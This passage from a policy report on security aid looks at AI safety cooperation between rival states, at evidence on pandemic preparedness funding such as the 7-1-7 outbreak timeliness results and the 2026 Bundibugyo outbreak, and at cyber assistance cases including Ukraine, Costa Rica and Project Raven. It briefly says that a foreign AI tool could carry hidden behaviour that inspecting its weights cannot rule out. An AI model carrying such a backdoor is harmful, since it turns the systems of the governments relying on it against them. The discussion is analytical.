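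AI may weaken one of Ding's two mechanisms. A capable model can answer a technician's questions at each step, in the local language, and adapt its advice to an old or unusual system. That could replace some of the tacit knowledge that visiting engineers supplied, though not what they learned from colleagues on site, such as that the backup generator never starts. The fear of exposure would remain and might grow, because the model gives better advice when the ministry shares more about its network, and under managed access the supplier can read everything the ministry shares.

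The fear of back doors carries over to AI tools almost unchanged. A government that gives a foreign AI tool wide access to its systems has to trust that nobody can turn the tool against it. Even if it downloads the model's weights, it cannot reliably rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting them.

Biddle's conflict of interest should be milder for some AI defences than for armies, because patched hospital software cannot be used to overthrow a president. But an intelligence service that learns of a flaw in common software may prefer to keep it secret for spying, while the donor wants it repaired. A minister may also dislike a system that logs who opened which file, since the log could expose corruption as well as intruders. Donors could avoid the first problem by reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers, so that the fix does not depend on what the recipient government wants.

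### Cooperation that does not hand over capability

The problem is most acute between rivals. The United States and China would each be safer if the other's AI systems did not fail dangerously, but neither wants to help the other build better ones. RAND points out that many safety methods would make a rival's systems both safer and better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make it follow democratic values or Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can attack networks can also be used to train models to attack them. Even research into how models work internally has inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

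RAND also worries, as with Pakistan's locks, that an army is more likely to put a more controllable model into a weapon, perhaps before the model is reliable enough. It therefore considers it safer to cooperate on non-technical matters, such as how to manage risk, which abilities should count as red lines, and how to report accidents. Other countries may be able to learn from China about reporting, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

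RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Withholding a safety method may therefore gain time, but it leaves the rival's systems less safe.

Bucknall and colleagues would allow more technical work. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm. By these criteria, they judge shared protocols and verification research easier than shared infrastructure or joint model testing.

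Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It need not reveal anything else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre may still learn about its security, and a rival that helps to design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

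Protocols mostly contain information both sides already know. They can define what counts as an AI incident, or explain how to protect a model's weights without disclosing any company's own defences. Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers provided for safety research can also be used to train harmful systems. Joint tests of whether AI models can help with biological or nuclear weapons could expose what each government knows about those weapons.

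Bucknall and colleagues judged kinds of work and did not test their judgements on actual projects. Those judgements also concern rivals at the frontier. A state with no AI industry poses little risk of overtaking the donor, so the donor can offer it more technical help. Such a state is also likely to need that help more, because an agreed format for reporting incidents does not repair systems.

Limited cooperation may still prepare the way for more. RAND argues for talking to Chinese experts now because the contact might be needed later, as it was for the Russian locks. Some contact between American and Chinese nuclear specialists has continued even as political relations have worsened. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford group's work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects that included protection against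 nuclear terrorism. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. But in July 2026, experts from the two countries met at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

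## Outcome studies: what pandemic preparedness funding has achieved

Pandemic preparedness has better evidence of results than most security aid, because outbreaks are common and health ministries often record when each one began, when it was detected and when the response started. Nobody can count the unauthorised launches that a warhead lock has prevented, for example. Even for pandemic preparedness, though, few studies can show that foreign money caused the results.

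### Where the money goes

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. In February 2014 the United States and about 30 partners launched the Global Health Security Agenda to help countries meet this requirement. Ebola was already spreading unrecognised in West Africa, where it went on to kill more than 11,000 people. Congress funded the agenda in response to the epidemic, and the United States put more than $1 billion into its first 17 partner countries.

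In 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) began offering external evaluations. A government assesses itself, and then a visiting team of foreign experts agrees on scores from 1 to 5 for about 50 indicators, such as whether laboratories can test for the main local diseases. An evaluation shows donors where the gaps are, but it doesn't come with funding.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, has paid to close some of those gaps since 2023. The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that by June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion and the Fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants to 67 projects covering 128 countries. It also counts $10.1 billion that the grants "unlocked", with $4.0 billion from the recipients' own budgets and $6.1 billion from other international sources. Some of that money would presumably have gone to health without the Fund, so the ratio of seven dollars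 "unlocked" for each dollar granted probably overstates its influence. The pledges are also small compared with the extra $10.5 billion of international money that preparedness requires every year, according to an estimate cited by Devex.

In its progress report for 2024–25, the Pandemic Fund (2026) reported that its projects had trained almost 90,000 community health workers and 2,402 field epidemiologists, and had set up or improved 353 laboratories. These are outputs, like the "secured" buildings in Russia, and some are vague. For example, the report uses a figure of more than 12,000 for surveillance systems in the text and for health facilities in the summary of highlights. In 71% of projects, staff reported a better capacity to detect disease, but they were assessing their own work.

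Outside reviewers have had few outcomes to assess. The Pandemic Fund's board approved its first grants, worth $338 million, on 19 July 2023, and an independent stocktaking review was complete by 31 October, according to the Fund's first progress report. The reviewers could examine how the Fund had chosen 19 projects from 179 proposals, but it was too early to examine whether the projects worked. The board allocated more than a third of the grant money, $499.6 million, only in February 2026.

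### How quickly countries notice an outbreak

The 7-1-7 target measures performance in real outbreaks. It gives a country seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to report it to the public health authorities, and seven more to complete a set of early actions, such as confirming the cause in a laboratory and protecting staff who treat patients. A donor of cyber defences could similarly record how long recipients take to detect, report and respond to break-ins.

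*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials in each country picked events that represented their main risks and had usable records. They reconstructed the dates and met to discuss what had caused delays. The table shows how many events met each target.

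| Type of event | Events | Detected in 7 days | Reported in 1 day | Early response complete in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector-borne diseases, such as dengue | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
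| Other, such as poisoning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 22 (54%) | 29 (71%) | 20 (49%) | 11 (27%) |

Countries did best with haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever. Donors had worked hard on these diseases after the West African Ebola epidemic, which may have helped, but the diseases are also frightening enough to get attention without foreign aid. No outbreak of a vaccine-preventable disease, such as measles or polio, met all three targets, perhaps because these diseases are more familiar.

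Officials named 41 causes of delayed detection, 25 of which arose in clinics and communities. The most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Reports and responses were more often delayed in district and provincial offices, and the most common problem in responding was a lack of immediately available money or other resources. National laboratories and emergency centres are attractive projects for donors, but they do little about either problem.

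These results probably overstate the five countries' performance, because officials judged their own work and chose well-documented events. When a date was missing for one of the early actions, the researchers used the latest date they had, which could make a response look faster than it was. Several of the researchers worked for Resolve to Save Lives, which helped devise the target. More fundamentally, the study had no baseline and no comparison group, so it cannot show what aid contributed.

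Studies that follow countries over time give slightly better evidence of what funding has achieved. Bochner and colleagues cite an analysis of 296 outbreaks in WHO's African region, which found that detection became faster between 2017 and 2019. They also report that Nigeria's median response time fell from six days to two after it set up a fund that could release money quickly for investigations. The Nigerian result is encouraging because the fund addressed a known cause of delay. But outbreaks before and after a change can differ in size, place and disease, and neither result is compared with that of a similar country without the change.

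*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* reports that the share of events in Cambodia with a complete early response within seven days rose from 50% in 2023 to 100% in the first seven months of 2025. This trend could be misleading, because Cambodia recorded only 8 events in 2023 but 23 in those seven months, and officials may have begun to log smaller outbreaks that were easier to handle. The paper also reports that only 8 of the 23 events in 2025 met the seven-day detection target, which cannot be right if the median detection time was five days, as stated elsewhere in the paper. Its three-year total implies that 15 events met the target in 2025.

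A donor could get better evidence by introducing a programme in some districts a year before others and comparing the two groups. If it chose the order at random, existing differences between the districts would matter much less.

### One virus in two countries

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda both declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine or treatment. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uganda met all three targets for detecting, reporting and responding to the outbreak. Uganda detected the virus six days after the first known case crossed the border, reported it the same day and finished the early response actions two days later. By 8 July it had confirmed 20 cases, 15 of them imported from Congo. *Six Months Into Ebola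 Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Congo had confirmed 11,114 cases and 5,433 deaths by 12 November.

Preparation probably explains part of the difference. After nearly two decades of outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses, Uganda had an 84-bed treatment unit, emergency stocks and trained teams, and the ministry appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirming the virus. But Uganda also had an easier task because it had heard informally about suspected cases across the border, whereas Congo had to recognise the disease first, in a region where armed groups attack villages and clinics. Even in Uganda, the alarm came from a community leader, three days after the patient had gone to a private hospital. The reviewers included officials from the ministry that ran the response.

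How long Congo took to detect the outbreak depends on when it began. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) dates the first known symptoms to 24 April and the first laboratory detection to 14 May, 20 days later. But allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reports that genome analyses suggest the virus was spreading by February, and that doctors had mistaken early infections for more common illnesses such as malaria.

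The 7-1-7 detection clock stops when anyone first records the event. If that was the community alert of 5 May, detection took 11 days counting from the April case, or about 11 weeks counting from mid-February. When surveillance misses the earliest cases, the clock also starts too late, so detection can look faster than it was until sequencing reveals an earlier start.

American aid cuts may have caused some of the delay. In 2025 the United States ended about 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, and then closed the agency. USAID had supported community surveillance and sample transport in eastern Congo. *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes the loss of this work as a likely contributor to the slow start, but the evidence is circumstantial because no published data show which activities had stopped in the affected districts.

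African outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 took a median of eight days to detect, and a quarter took 28 days or more. Mirugwe also considers the delay well outside this earlier range, which is fair if the virus was spreading from February but too strong if the delay was 20 days.

Equipment alone would not have solved the problem. Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, points out that scientists had known about the virus for nearly two decades and that tests for it existed, but the system for getting them into use was weak. On 2 June the Pandemic Fund offered up to $220.6 million for the Ebola response (allAfrica, *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response*, 2026). About 80% of it came from existing projects in Congo and eight other countries, so some of it was money meant for future preparedness. According to Cullinan, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained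 in November that large sums had still not reached many front-line workers.

Neighbouring countries remained exposed to Ebola. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that in October a traveller from Congo died of the disease in Kenya after passing through Uganda.

### Why high scores seemed to go with more deaths

The Global Health Security Index scores countries' preparedness using public information. Its first edition, in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both later had very high numbers of COVID-19 deaths. Early papers found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per person, which suggested that the index measured the wrong things or that preparedness did not help.

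Part of the explanation is that countries with better surveillance record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while a poorly prepared one loses 1,500 per million and records 40%. The well-prepared country's official death rate would be 900 per million, 50% higher than the other's 600, although its true death rate was a third lower. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

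*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems in steps, holding countries' pre-pandemic income constant. Based on reported deaths, a 10% increase in the index was associated with a death rate about 3% higher after 300 days. After correcting for missing deaths, the rate was 7% lower, and after also correcting for age, it was about 10% lower. The last estimate is barely statistically significant, with a 95% range from no difference to a reduction of nearly 20%. The association was stronger after 100 days, when the rate was 16% lower.

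The result also depended on when deaths were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the United Kingdom and the larger European Union countries, and found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. The first wave had hit some well-connected western European countries hard before others had many cases.

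Researchers still disagree about whether preparedness scores predict how well countries handle a pandemic. In 2022 Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet*, using estimates adjusted for under-reporting and age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Low infection rates were more strongly associated with trust in government and in other people, which is much harder for donors to fund than a laboratory.

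Even a firm link between scores and survival would not show that aid saves lives, because most of the highest-scoring countries built their health systems with their own money. Scores can also leave out problems that arise in practice. Bochner and colleagues found that 40 of the 291 obstacles and advantages named by officials had no match in WHO's external evaluations. The unmatched items included conflict, lack of a mobile signal and distrust of health workers.

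### Teaching countries to make flu vaccine

Preparedness aid can also give a country the means to make its own vaccines. In 2006 the world's factories could make about 1.5 billion doses of pandemic flu vaccine a year, and rich countries were likely to buy most of them. WHO responded with a ten-year plan that included seed grants, mostly of a few million dollars each, for 14 vaccine makers in countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Romania, Thailand and Vietnam. WHO also arranged training and access to production methods.

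The programme's technical advisers credited it with adding capacity for 338 million to 600 million pandemic doses by 2015. World capacity rose to about 6.4 billion doses over the same period, so the grants account for at most roughly a tenth of the growth, and large established manufacturers probably account for most of the rest. These figures are for theoretical capacity, which assumes that factories have enough eggs to grow the virus in and switch all their lines to one vaccine.

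Some of the plants have lasted. Brazil's Butantan Institute supplies the country's annual flu campaign, the South Korean company Green Cross exports its vaccine, and Vietnam licensed a seasonal vaccine from its state institute in 2019. Romania's Cantacuzino Institute made a pandemic vaccine in 2009 but later stopped producing flu vaccine. A factory needs customers every year to keep its staff and its licence, and many poorer countries buy little seasonal flu vaccine. Brazil's government bought tens of millions of doses from Butantan, which had been learning the process from the French company Sanofi since 1999. WHO's grant may have helped, but the Butantan plant would probably have existed without it.

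COVID-19 tested whether the skills were adaptable. Manufacturers in Brazil, Thailand and Vietnam used their flu facilities to make an experimental COVID-19 vaccine and had it in human trials by 2021, which is good evidence that their skills extended beyond flu vaccines. But none of them got it to the public while vaccines were scarce.

One lesson for donors is that programmes may not outlast their funding. In Mirugwe's summary of a review of donor-funded health programmes in Africa, fewer than four in five continued after their original funding ended. A programme can also count as continuing while doing much less than before.

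### Samples in return for vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of new viruses, which often come from countries that cannot afford the resulting vaccines. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in early 2007 after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister argued that the country was giving away samples that companies would turn into products and sell back at prices it could not afford. Other governments replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians.

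Under a 2011 compromise among WHO's members, laboratories share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that benefit from the system pay into a preparedness fund and promise to give WHO part of their vaccines or medicines in an emergency. The agreement covers only pandemic flu, so it did not apply to COVID-19 or Ebola.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea. Participating companies would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that share as a donation. Countries cannot join the agreement until they settle an annex containing the detailed rules on samples, which they were still negotiating in May 2026, according to EMJ's *Pandemic Risk Outpacing Investments*. Poorer countries want guaranteed benefits, while countries with large drug industries worry that strict conditions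 will slow research.

The United States left WHO in January 2026 but still provides health aid. According to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*, it promised $4.6 billion to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its new bilateral health agreements with African governments link money to domestic spending and, in some negotiations, to sharing samples and data. Zimbabwe broke off talks in early 2026, objecting that it would have to give up biological material with no guarantee of access to the resulting medicines.

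Such a deal gives donors early warning in return for help. It could also weaken that warning if governments start withholding samples until they are offered enough in return.

### Collecting viruses and building laboratories

Most preparedness aid has little dual-use risk. A nurse who learns to recognise Ebola has not learned anything useful for an attack. The risk is greater when a project looks for new viruses that might cause a pandemic.

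In October 2021 USAID announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to sample wild animals in up to 12 countries for unknown viruses and study which of them might infect people. Researchers expected to find thousands of new viruses. Supporters argued that the work would train local scientists and give vaccine developers a head start.

Critics, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, argued that the defensive benefit was small because nobody can make and test vaccines for thousands of animal viruses that may never infect anyone. They also thought the harm could be very large, because collectors might infect themselves and a public list of the most dangerous viruses would help anyone able to make one. AI that gave more people that ability would make the list more dangerous, and the list, like a model's weights, could not be recalled once published.

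USAID cancelled DEEP VZN in 2023, after biosecurity officials in the White House and members of Congress raised objections. There is no evidence that the project caused an outbreak or helped an attacker, so the decision depended on a judgement about a rare but very large harm. A donor can keep many of the benefits without this risk by paying local scientists to test sick people and livestock, since the viruses they find are already causing harm.

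Countries need some secure laboratories to diagnose dangerous diseases. The American threat-reduction program, which began as an effort to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, paid for a large one in the country of Georgia. Many governments wanted more after COVID-19. In 2023, researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 69 laboratories of the highest containment level in operation, under construction or planned, in 27 countries. Most of these are not funded by foreign aid.

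The 2021 edition of the Global Health Security Index found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, which includes work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The index relies on public documents, so it may miss unpublished rules, but it may also count rules that nobody enforces.

A poorly maintained laboratory can be worse than none. If its air filters break, it can expose its neighbours to pathogens that would otherwise not have been there, whereas a uranium store with a broken alarm is about as safe as it was before a donor fitted the alarm. War creates a similar danger. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, WHO advised the Ukrainian health ministry to destroy dangerous pathogens in its laboratories in case an attack released them.

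## Case reports: cyber assistance to governments, and cases of misuse

Few governments publish dates for break-ins to their networks the way they do for disease outbreaks, so most evidence on cyber assistance comes from accounts of individual countries. Many of the people who wrote these accounts had given or received the assistance.

Donors call this kind of aid cyber capacity building. They help a government set up a national response team, which takes reports of attacks and helps victims recover, and a security operations centre, which monitors government networks around the clock. They advise on laws that let police use electronic evidence and work with police abroad. These laws often follow the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with 68 members by early 2023. Donors also train police and technicians, pay for computers and software, and may send specialists for a few weeks after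 a serious attack.

### How little donors have measured

GAO's *Global Cybercrime* (2023) examined the aid that the US Departments of State, Justice and Homeland Security gave other countries to fight cybercrime. The State Department, which leads on foreign assistance, had never evaluated this work as a whole. It planned to evaluate one forensics training centre in Estonia, which ranked third of 194 countries in an international cybersecurity index. A good result there would have shown little about whether the aid worked in poorer countries.

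The departments did ask trainees whether courses were useful, and they counted arrests, requests for more training and countries applying to join the Budapest Convention. These numbers are hard to interpret. For example, a request for another course may mean that the first one was good, or that the people who took it have since left their jobs.

Trained staff often leave. American officials and outside experts told GAO that trainees moved to better-paid private jobs or other parts of the police without passing on what they had learned. One expert had trained officers who had no computers. Some senior officials did not let their staff use new methods, and some trainees got their places through political influence, much as Biddle found in foreign armies.

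In a broader evaluation finished in June 2025, the State Department reported significant progress on three of the programme's four goals, including new cybercrime laws and membership of treaties and information-sharing networks. On the fourth goal, enforcement, it found more arrests and convictions in a few priority countries but room for improvement. A country needs a cybercrime law before it can prosecute anyone, but the law alone doesn't stop attacks. Arrests may also rise because crime has risen.

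Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre rates countries from 1 ("start-up") to 5 ("dynamic") in areas such as policy, skills, law and technology. *Cybersecurity Capacity Building* (Creese, Dutton and colleagues, 2020) used ratings for 73 countries to test whether those with higher capacity had better results. The average rating was 1.67, and 58 countries scored below 2. After controlling for income and internet use, the researchers found that a rating one stage higher was associated with 18 percentage points less unlicensed software, which often misses security updates. Higher ratings were also associated with more use of digital technology by individuals, companies and governments.

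The measure closest to actual safety was the share of computers that had encountered malicious software, which averaged 23%. A rating one stage higher was associated with a share about 5 percentage points lower. But the data cover only 41 countries, and the 95% range runs from roughly 15 points lower to 5 points higher, so they can't distinguish a large benefit from none. The measure also includes only computers running Microsoft's security products, and a computer that encounters malicious software may well block it.

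Another result is partly circular. Countries with higher ratings had more political freedom, but laws that protect free expression raise a country's rating. More importantly, Creese and colleagues measured capacity, not aid, so their results have the same limitation as those based on pandemic preparedness scores.

By 2024 Oxford and its partners had used the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for more than 120 reviews in over 85 countries, according to Cybil Portal's *Portal of Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM) Review Reports* (2024). Researchers could use these reviews for better studies, comparing countries reviewed twice to see whether those with more aid improved faster. They can also run experiments, for example by warning some owners of vulnerable systems before others.

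### Ukraine before and after the invasion

Ukraine had suffered serious Russian cyberattacks long before 2022. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in December 2015 and caused a blackout in Kyiv a year later. In 2017 the NotPetya worm spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, according to a US government estimate. Because attacks on Ukraine could spread to donors' own countries, donors had a selfish reason to help it.

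For several years, foreign governments and companies trained Ukrainian specialists and advised on laws. The State Department said it spent $40 million on this work between 2017 and May 2022. Shortly before the invasion, a team from US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, searched Ukrainian networks for intruders.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it also launched cyberattacks that wiped government computers and disabled thousands of satellite modems. *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* (Beecroft, 2022) counts around 800 cyberattacks on Ukrainian targets by the end of March. Ukraine's seven cybersecurity agencies could not handle this many attacks alone.

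As emergency help, security companies gave Ukrainian users free or additional protection, and companies and foreign agencies shared warnings about Russian methods. Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped the government move data to servers abroad, which Ukrainian law had forbidden until a week before the invasion. Cloudflare, an American internet company, set its servers in Ukraine to stop working if anyone disconnected them, so that a captured machine would be of little use.

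Britain tried an unusual arrangement in which Ukrainian agencies told commercial security companies what they needed and the British government paid. Volunteers also organised help through the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, a group of mostly Western companies. The Record's *Cyber companies’ aid to Ukraine is vital, report says* describes this effort as ad hoc and limited.

Nobody has published a reliable total cost. Britain's first package was worth £6.35 million. Microsoft valued its technology aid at more than $400 million up to the end of 2023, but that figure covered much besides security, and a company can choose what value to put on services it gives away.

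Russian cyberattacks did far less damage than many experts had expected. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called Ukraine's defence arguably "the most effective defensive cyber activity in history". Ukrainian officials told Beecroft that foreign assistance had been vital. However, all ten people he thanks for their help worked for organisations that had given or received such assistance. He also sets out several other explanations for Russia's limited success.

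| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign help stopped attacks | Defenders blocked an attack on the power grid in April 2022 | Donors and recipients supplied most of the accounts |
| Ukraine had learned from earlier attacks | It had more experience of Russian attacks than any other country | Some of what it learned came from foreign training |
| Russia prepared badly | It soon went back to simple attacks | It may have done so because better attacks had failed |
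| Russia used missiles or saved its best tools | A missile can also destroy a power station | Outsiders cannot see what Russia held back |
| Russia preferred spying to sabotage | It has often broken into networks to gather intelligence | Successful spying stays hidden, so defences may look better than they are |

The grid attack is the best evidence that the defence worked. A Russian military hacking unit had caused the 2016 blackout with an earlier version of the same malware. This time Ukraine's response team stopped the attack with help from Microsoft and ESET, a Slovak security company, but grid operators had also had six years to prepare. The same unit still caused a power cut in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes, according to Mandiant, an American security company.

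Beecroft warned that Russia might need many months to prepare more harmful attacks. In August 2023, Ukrainian sources said that Ukraine had not lost any major system since the invasion. That December, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. Ukrainian investigators said the hackers had been inside its network since at least May. Foreign help therefore did not protect every vital company, though it is unclear how much help Kyivstar had received.

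Later assessments give different reasons for Russia's limited success. Lee, Amrani and Aungsusuknarumol (2024) attribute it partly to aid led by private companies, though Lee worked for the volunteer collaborative. The Cipher Brief's *Equipping U.S. Partners in Cyberspace is a Must* (2022) gives partial credit to prewar American programmes, and CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* emphasises Ukraine's own preparation. All of them could be right, because none attributes the outcome to a single factor. Carnegie's introduction to the series that included Beecroft's paper described most of its conclusions about the cyber war as hypotheses.

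The accounts are more useful for showing how particular kinds of help worked. After years of advice and training, the government still relied on servers inside Ukraine, which missiles could destroy. Moving the data abroad reduced that danger within weeks. Beecroft concludes that long-term training is valuable but no substitute for rapid help during an attack. Such help depended heavily on a few American companies that chose to side with Ukraine and might not make a similar choice in another war.

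### Costa Rica's ransomware attacks

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other government agencies with ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Conti also stole more than 672 gigabytes of data, according to CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica*. The group first demanded $10 million and later $20 million. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency when he took office in May, and at the end of that month another attack hit the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The attacks disrupted the ministry's and the fund's digital services for more than two months, according to Lawfare.

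The United States sent experts immediately. In March 2023, at Chaves's request, it announced a further $25 million, or about $5 per Costa Rican. By then, another attack had encrypted 12 servers at the transport ministry. According to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023), most of the money was for a security operations centre in the science and technology ministry, and the rest was for training, hardware and software licences. U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023) describes a separate $9.8 million military package to give the security ministry its own operations centre by 2026.

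The American government may also have had diplomatic motives. It announced the $25 million at a summit for democracies. In August 2023, the same month as the military package, Costa Rica issued a decree that in effect barred Chinese suppliers from its 5G mobile networks. The timing does not prove a deal, but a donor that gets the diplomatic result it wants has less reason to check whether the operations centre works.

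Three years later, some of the results looked durable. MICITT's *Memoria 2025-2026*, the science and technology ministry's annual report, describes a permanent cybersecurity directorate with 21 staff, which replaced the emergency arrangements and helped the government end the state of emergency. Ministries and other essential institutions had received American-funded security tools and technical support. However, the ministry was still reviewing how much American money remained to be paid out before the project could meet its goals.

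MICITT also reports that the directorate detects and contains attacks faster, but gives no times. It notes that Costa Rica ranked among the five most mature countries in Latin America and the Caribbean for cybersecurity, a ranking based on its institutions rather than the number of successful attacks. In November 2024 ransomware forced the state fuel company to process sales by hand, and American experts had to come back to help. FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its capabilities against cyber threats* (2026) describes rising intrusion attempts and continuing gaps in preparedness. FIAP, a Spanish public body, runs a European aid project in the country, so it has some reason to stress those gaps.

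Even if Costa Rica has had fewer serious attacks since 2022, the American money may not be the reason. Conti shut down in May 2022, while its victims were still recovering. Spain, the European Union and South Korea helped too, and Costa Rica made its own reforms. Donors also tend to arrive after a country's worst year. If a country suffers one severe attack every ten years, the nine years after it will usually look better with or without aid.

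In Albania, the attacker was a hostile state rather than a criminal gang. Iranian hackers disrupted government services in July 2022, and the FBI and Microsoft helped investigate. The hackers attacked the border police's systems in September, just after Albania expelled Iran's diplomats. Emergency help can restore services and establish how intruders got in, but it may not deter a government with a political reason to attack again.

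### Using the help against critics

Costa Rica's new forensic laboratory serves the intelligence service as well as the ministry and judicial police. There is no sign of abuse, but investigators could use the same tools to recover messages from journalists as well as criminals. The successes that American agencies reported to GAO include an arrest in the Philippines after police monitored terrorist groups' social media, and a government could also use that skill to follow its opponents.

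American contractors had worked in the United Arab Emirates since about 2008 on a unit that was supposed to watch for terrorists. In January 2019, Reuters reported that the unit had become an operation called Project Raven, which more than a dozen former American intelligence staff joined. Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the National Security Agency, said that managers first told recruits they would defend the country's networks, then explained in a second, secret briefing that the work was offensive.

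The team spied on militants and foreign governments, but also on the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor and the British journalist Rori Donaghy. It used a tool called Karma that could break into some iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Around the beginning of 2016, the Emirati government moved the project from CyberPoint, an American contractor, to DarkMatter, a local company. Some of the Americans went home and others joined DarkMatter. Stroud said she objected after learning that the team was also targeting Americans.

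CyberPoint had needed an American licence to do this work. According to a 2021 agreement between US prosecutors and three of the former staff, the licence prohibited targeting Americans and required official approval before anyone shared information about attacking computer networks. The three men continued similar work for the Emirati company without a licence, although they had heard several times that they needed one. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million in total and accepted a lifetime ban on American security clearances. In return, prosecutors would drop the charges if the men kept to the agreement.

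The missing safeguard was an enforceable rule against targeting peaceful critics, with someone outside the unit checking its list of targets. Prosecutors described licence conditions that protected Americans and American secrets, but not Emirati activists. Reuters found that the team had spied on dissidents before the move to DarkMatter, so enforcing the licence more strictly after the move would not have been enough.

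Under managed access, an AI developer might notice a government attacking a journalist's phone, but only if it monitors the government for abuse as well as watching for criminals with stolen keys.

The European Union set up an emergency trust fund for Africa in 2015, mainly to address the causes of irregular migration. Privacy International and other campaign groups complained that officials were using the fund to pay for surveillance without first checking properly for dangers. Their examples included drones, a wiretapping centre and a device for tracking mobile phones, all for Niger.

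In November 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the European Commission had not properly assessed the human rights risks of such projects before funding them. The Commission had taken some precautions but could not show that they amounted to a consistent assessment. The Ombudsman recommended a separate human rights assessment for each future project, with measures to reduce any risks. She did not establish that any recipient had misused its equipment.

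An assessment before the transfer would have been a useful safeguard, but it cannot guarantee who will control the equipment later. In July 2023 soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, and any surveillance equipment the police already had became available to the new military rulers. A donor can reduce this risk by supplying equipment that needs regular updates and reserving the right to stop the updates.

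The Leahy law, a different kind of safeguard, bans American aid to foreign security units when there is credible information that they have committed gross violations of human rights. Experts told GAO that the vetting added work and confused some participants. The vetting also relies on a unit's past conduct, so it would not exclude a new unit with no record. The law would not have applied to Project Raven, because the Emirati government was paying contractors, not receiving American aid.

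Both cases show how assistance can turn into surveillance, but neither can be used to estimate how often it does. The public knows about Project Raven largely because insiders talked to reporters, and similar units may remain secret. No one has a complete count of governments that received such help and used it properly, either. Successes are easier to find because donors announce them, so a collection of published cases can make aid look either more dangerous or more effective than it usually is.

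### Corruption in buying security software

Officials can also misuse cyber assistance by stealing it. The Atlantic Council's *The impact of corruption on cybersecurity* (2024) urges governments in the global South to reduce corruption in the purchase of critical network software. If an official takes a bribe to choose a poor product, the accounts will show money spent on security while the network remains vulnerable. Auditors may not notice, because it is harder to judge a fair price for a security licence than for a lorry.

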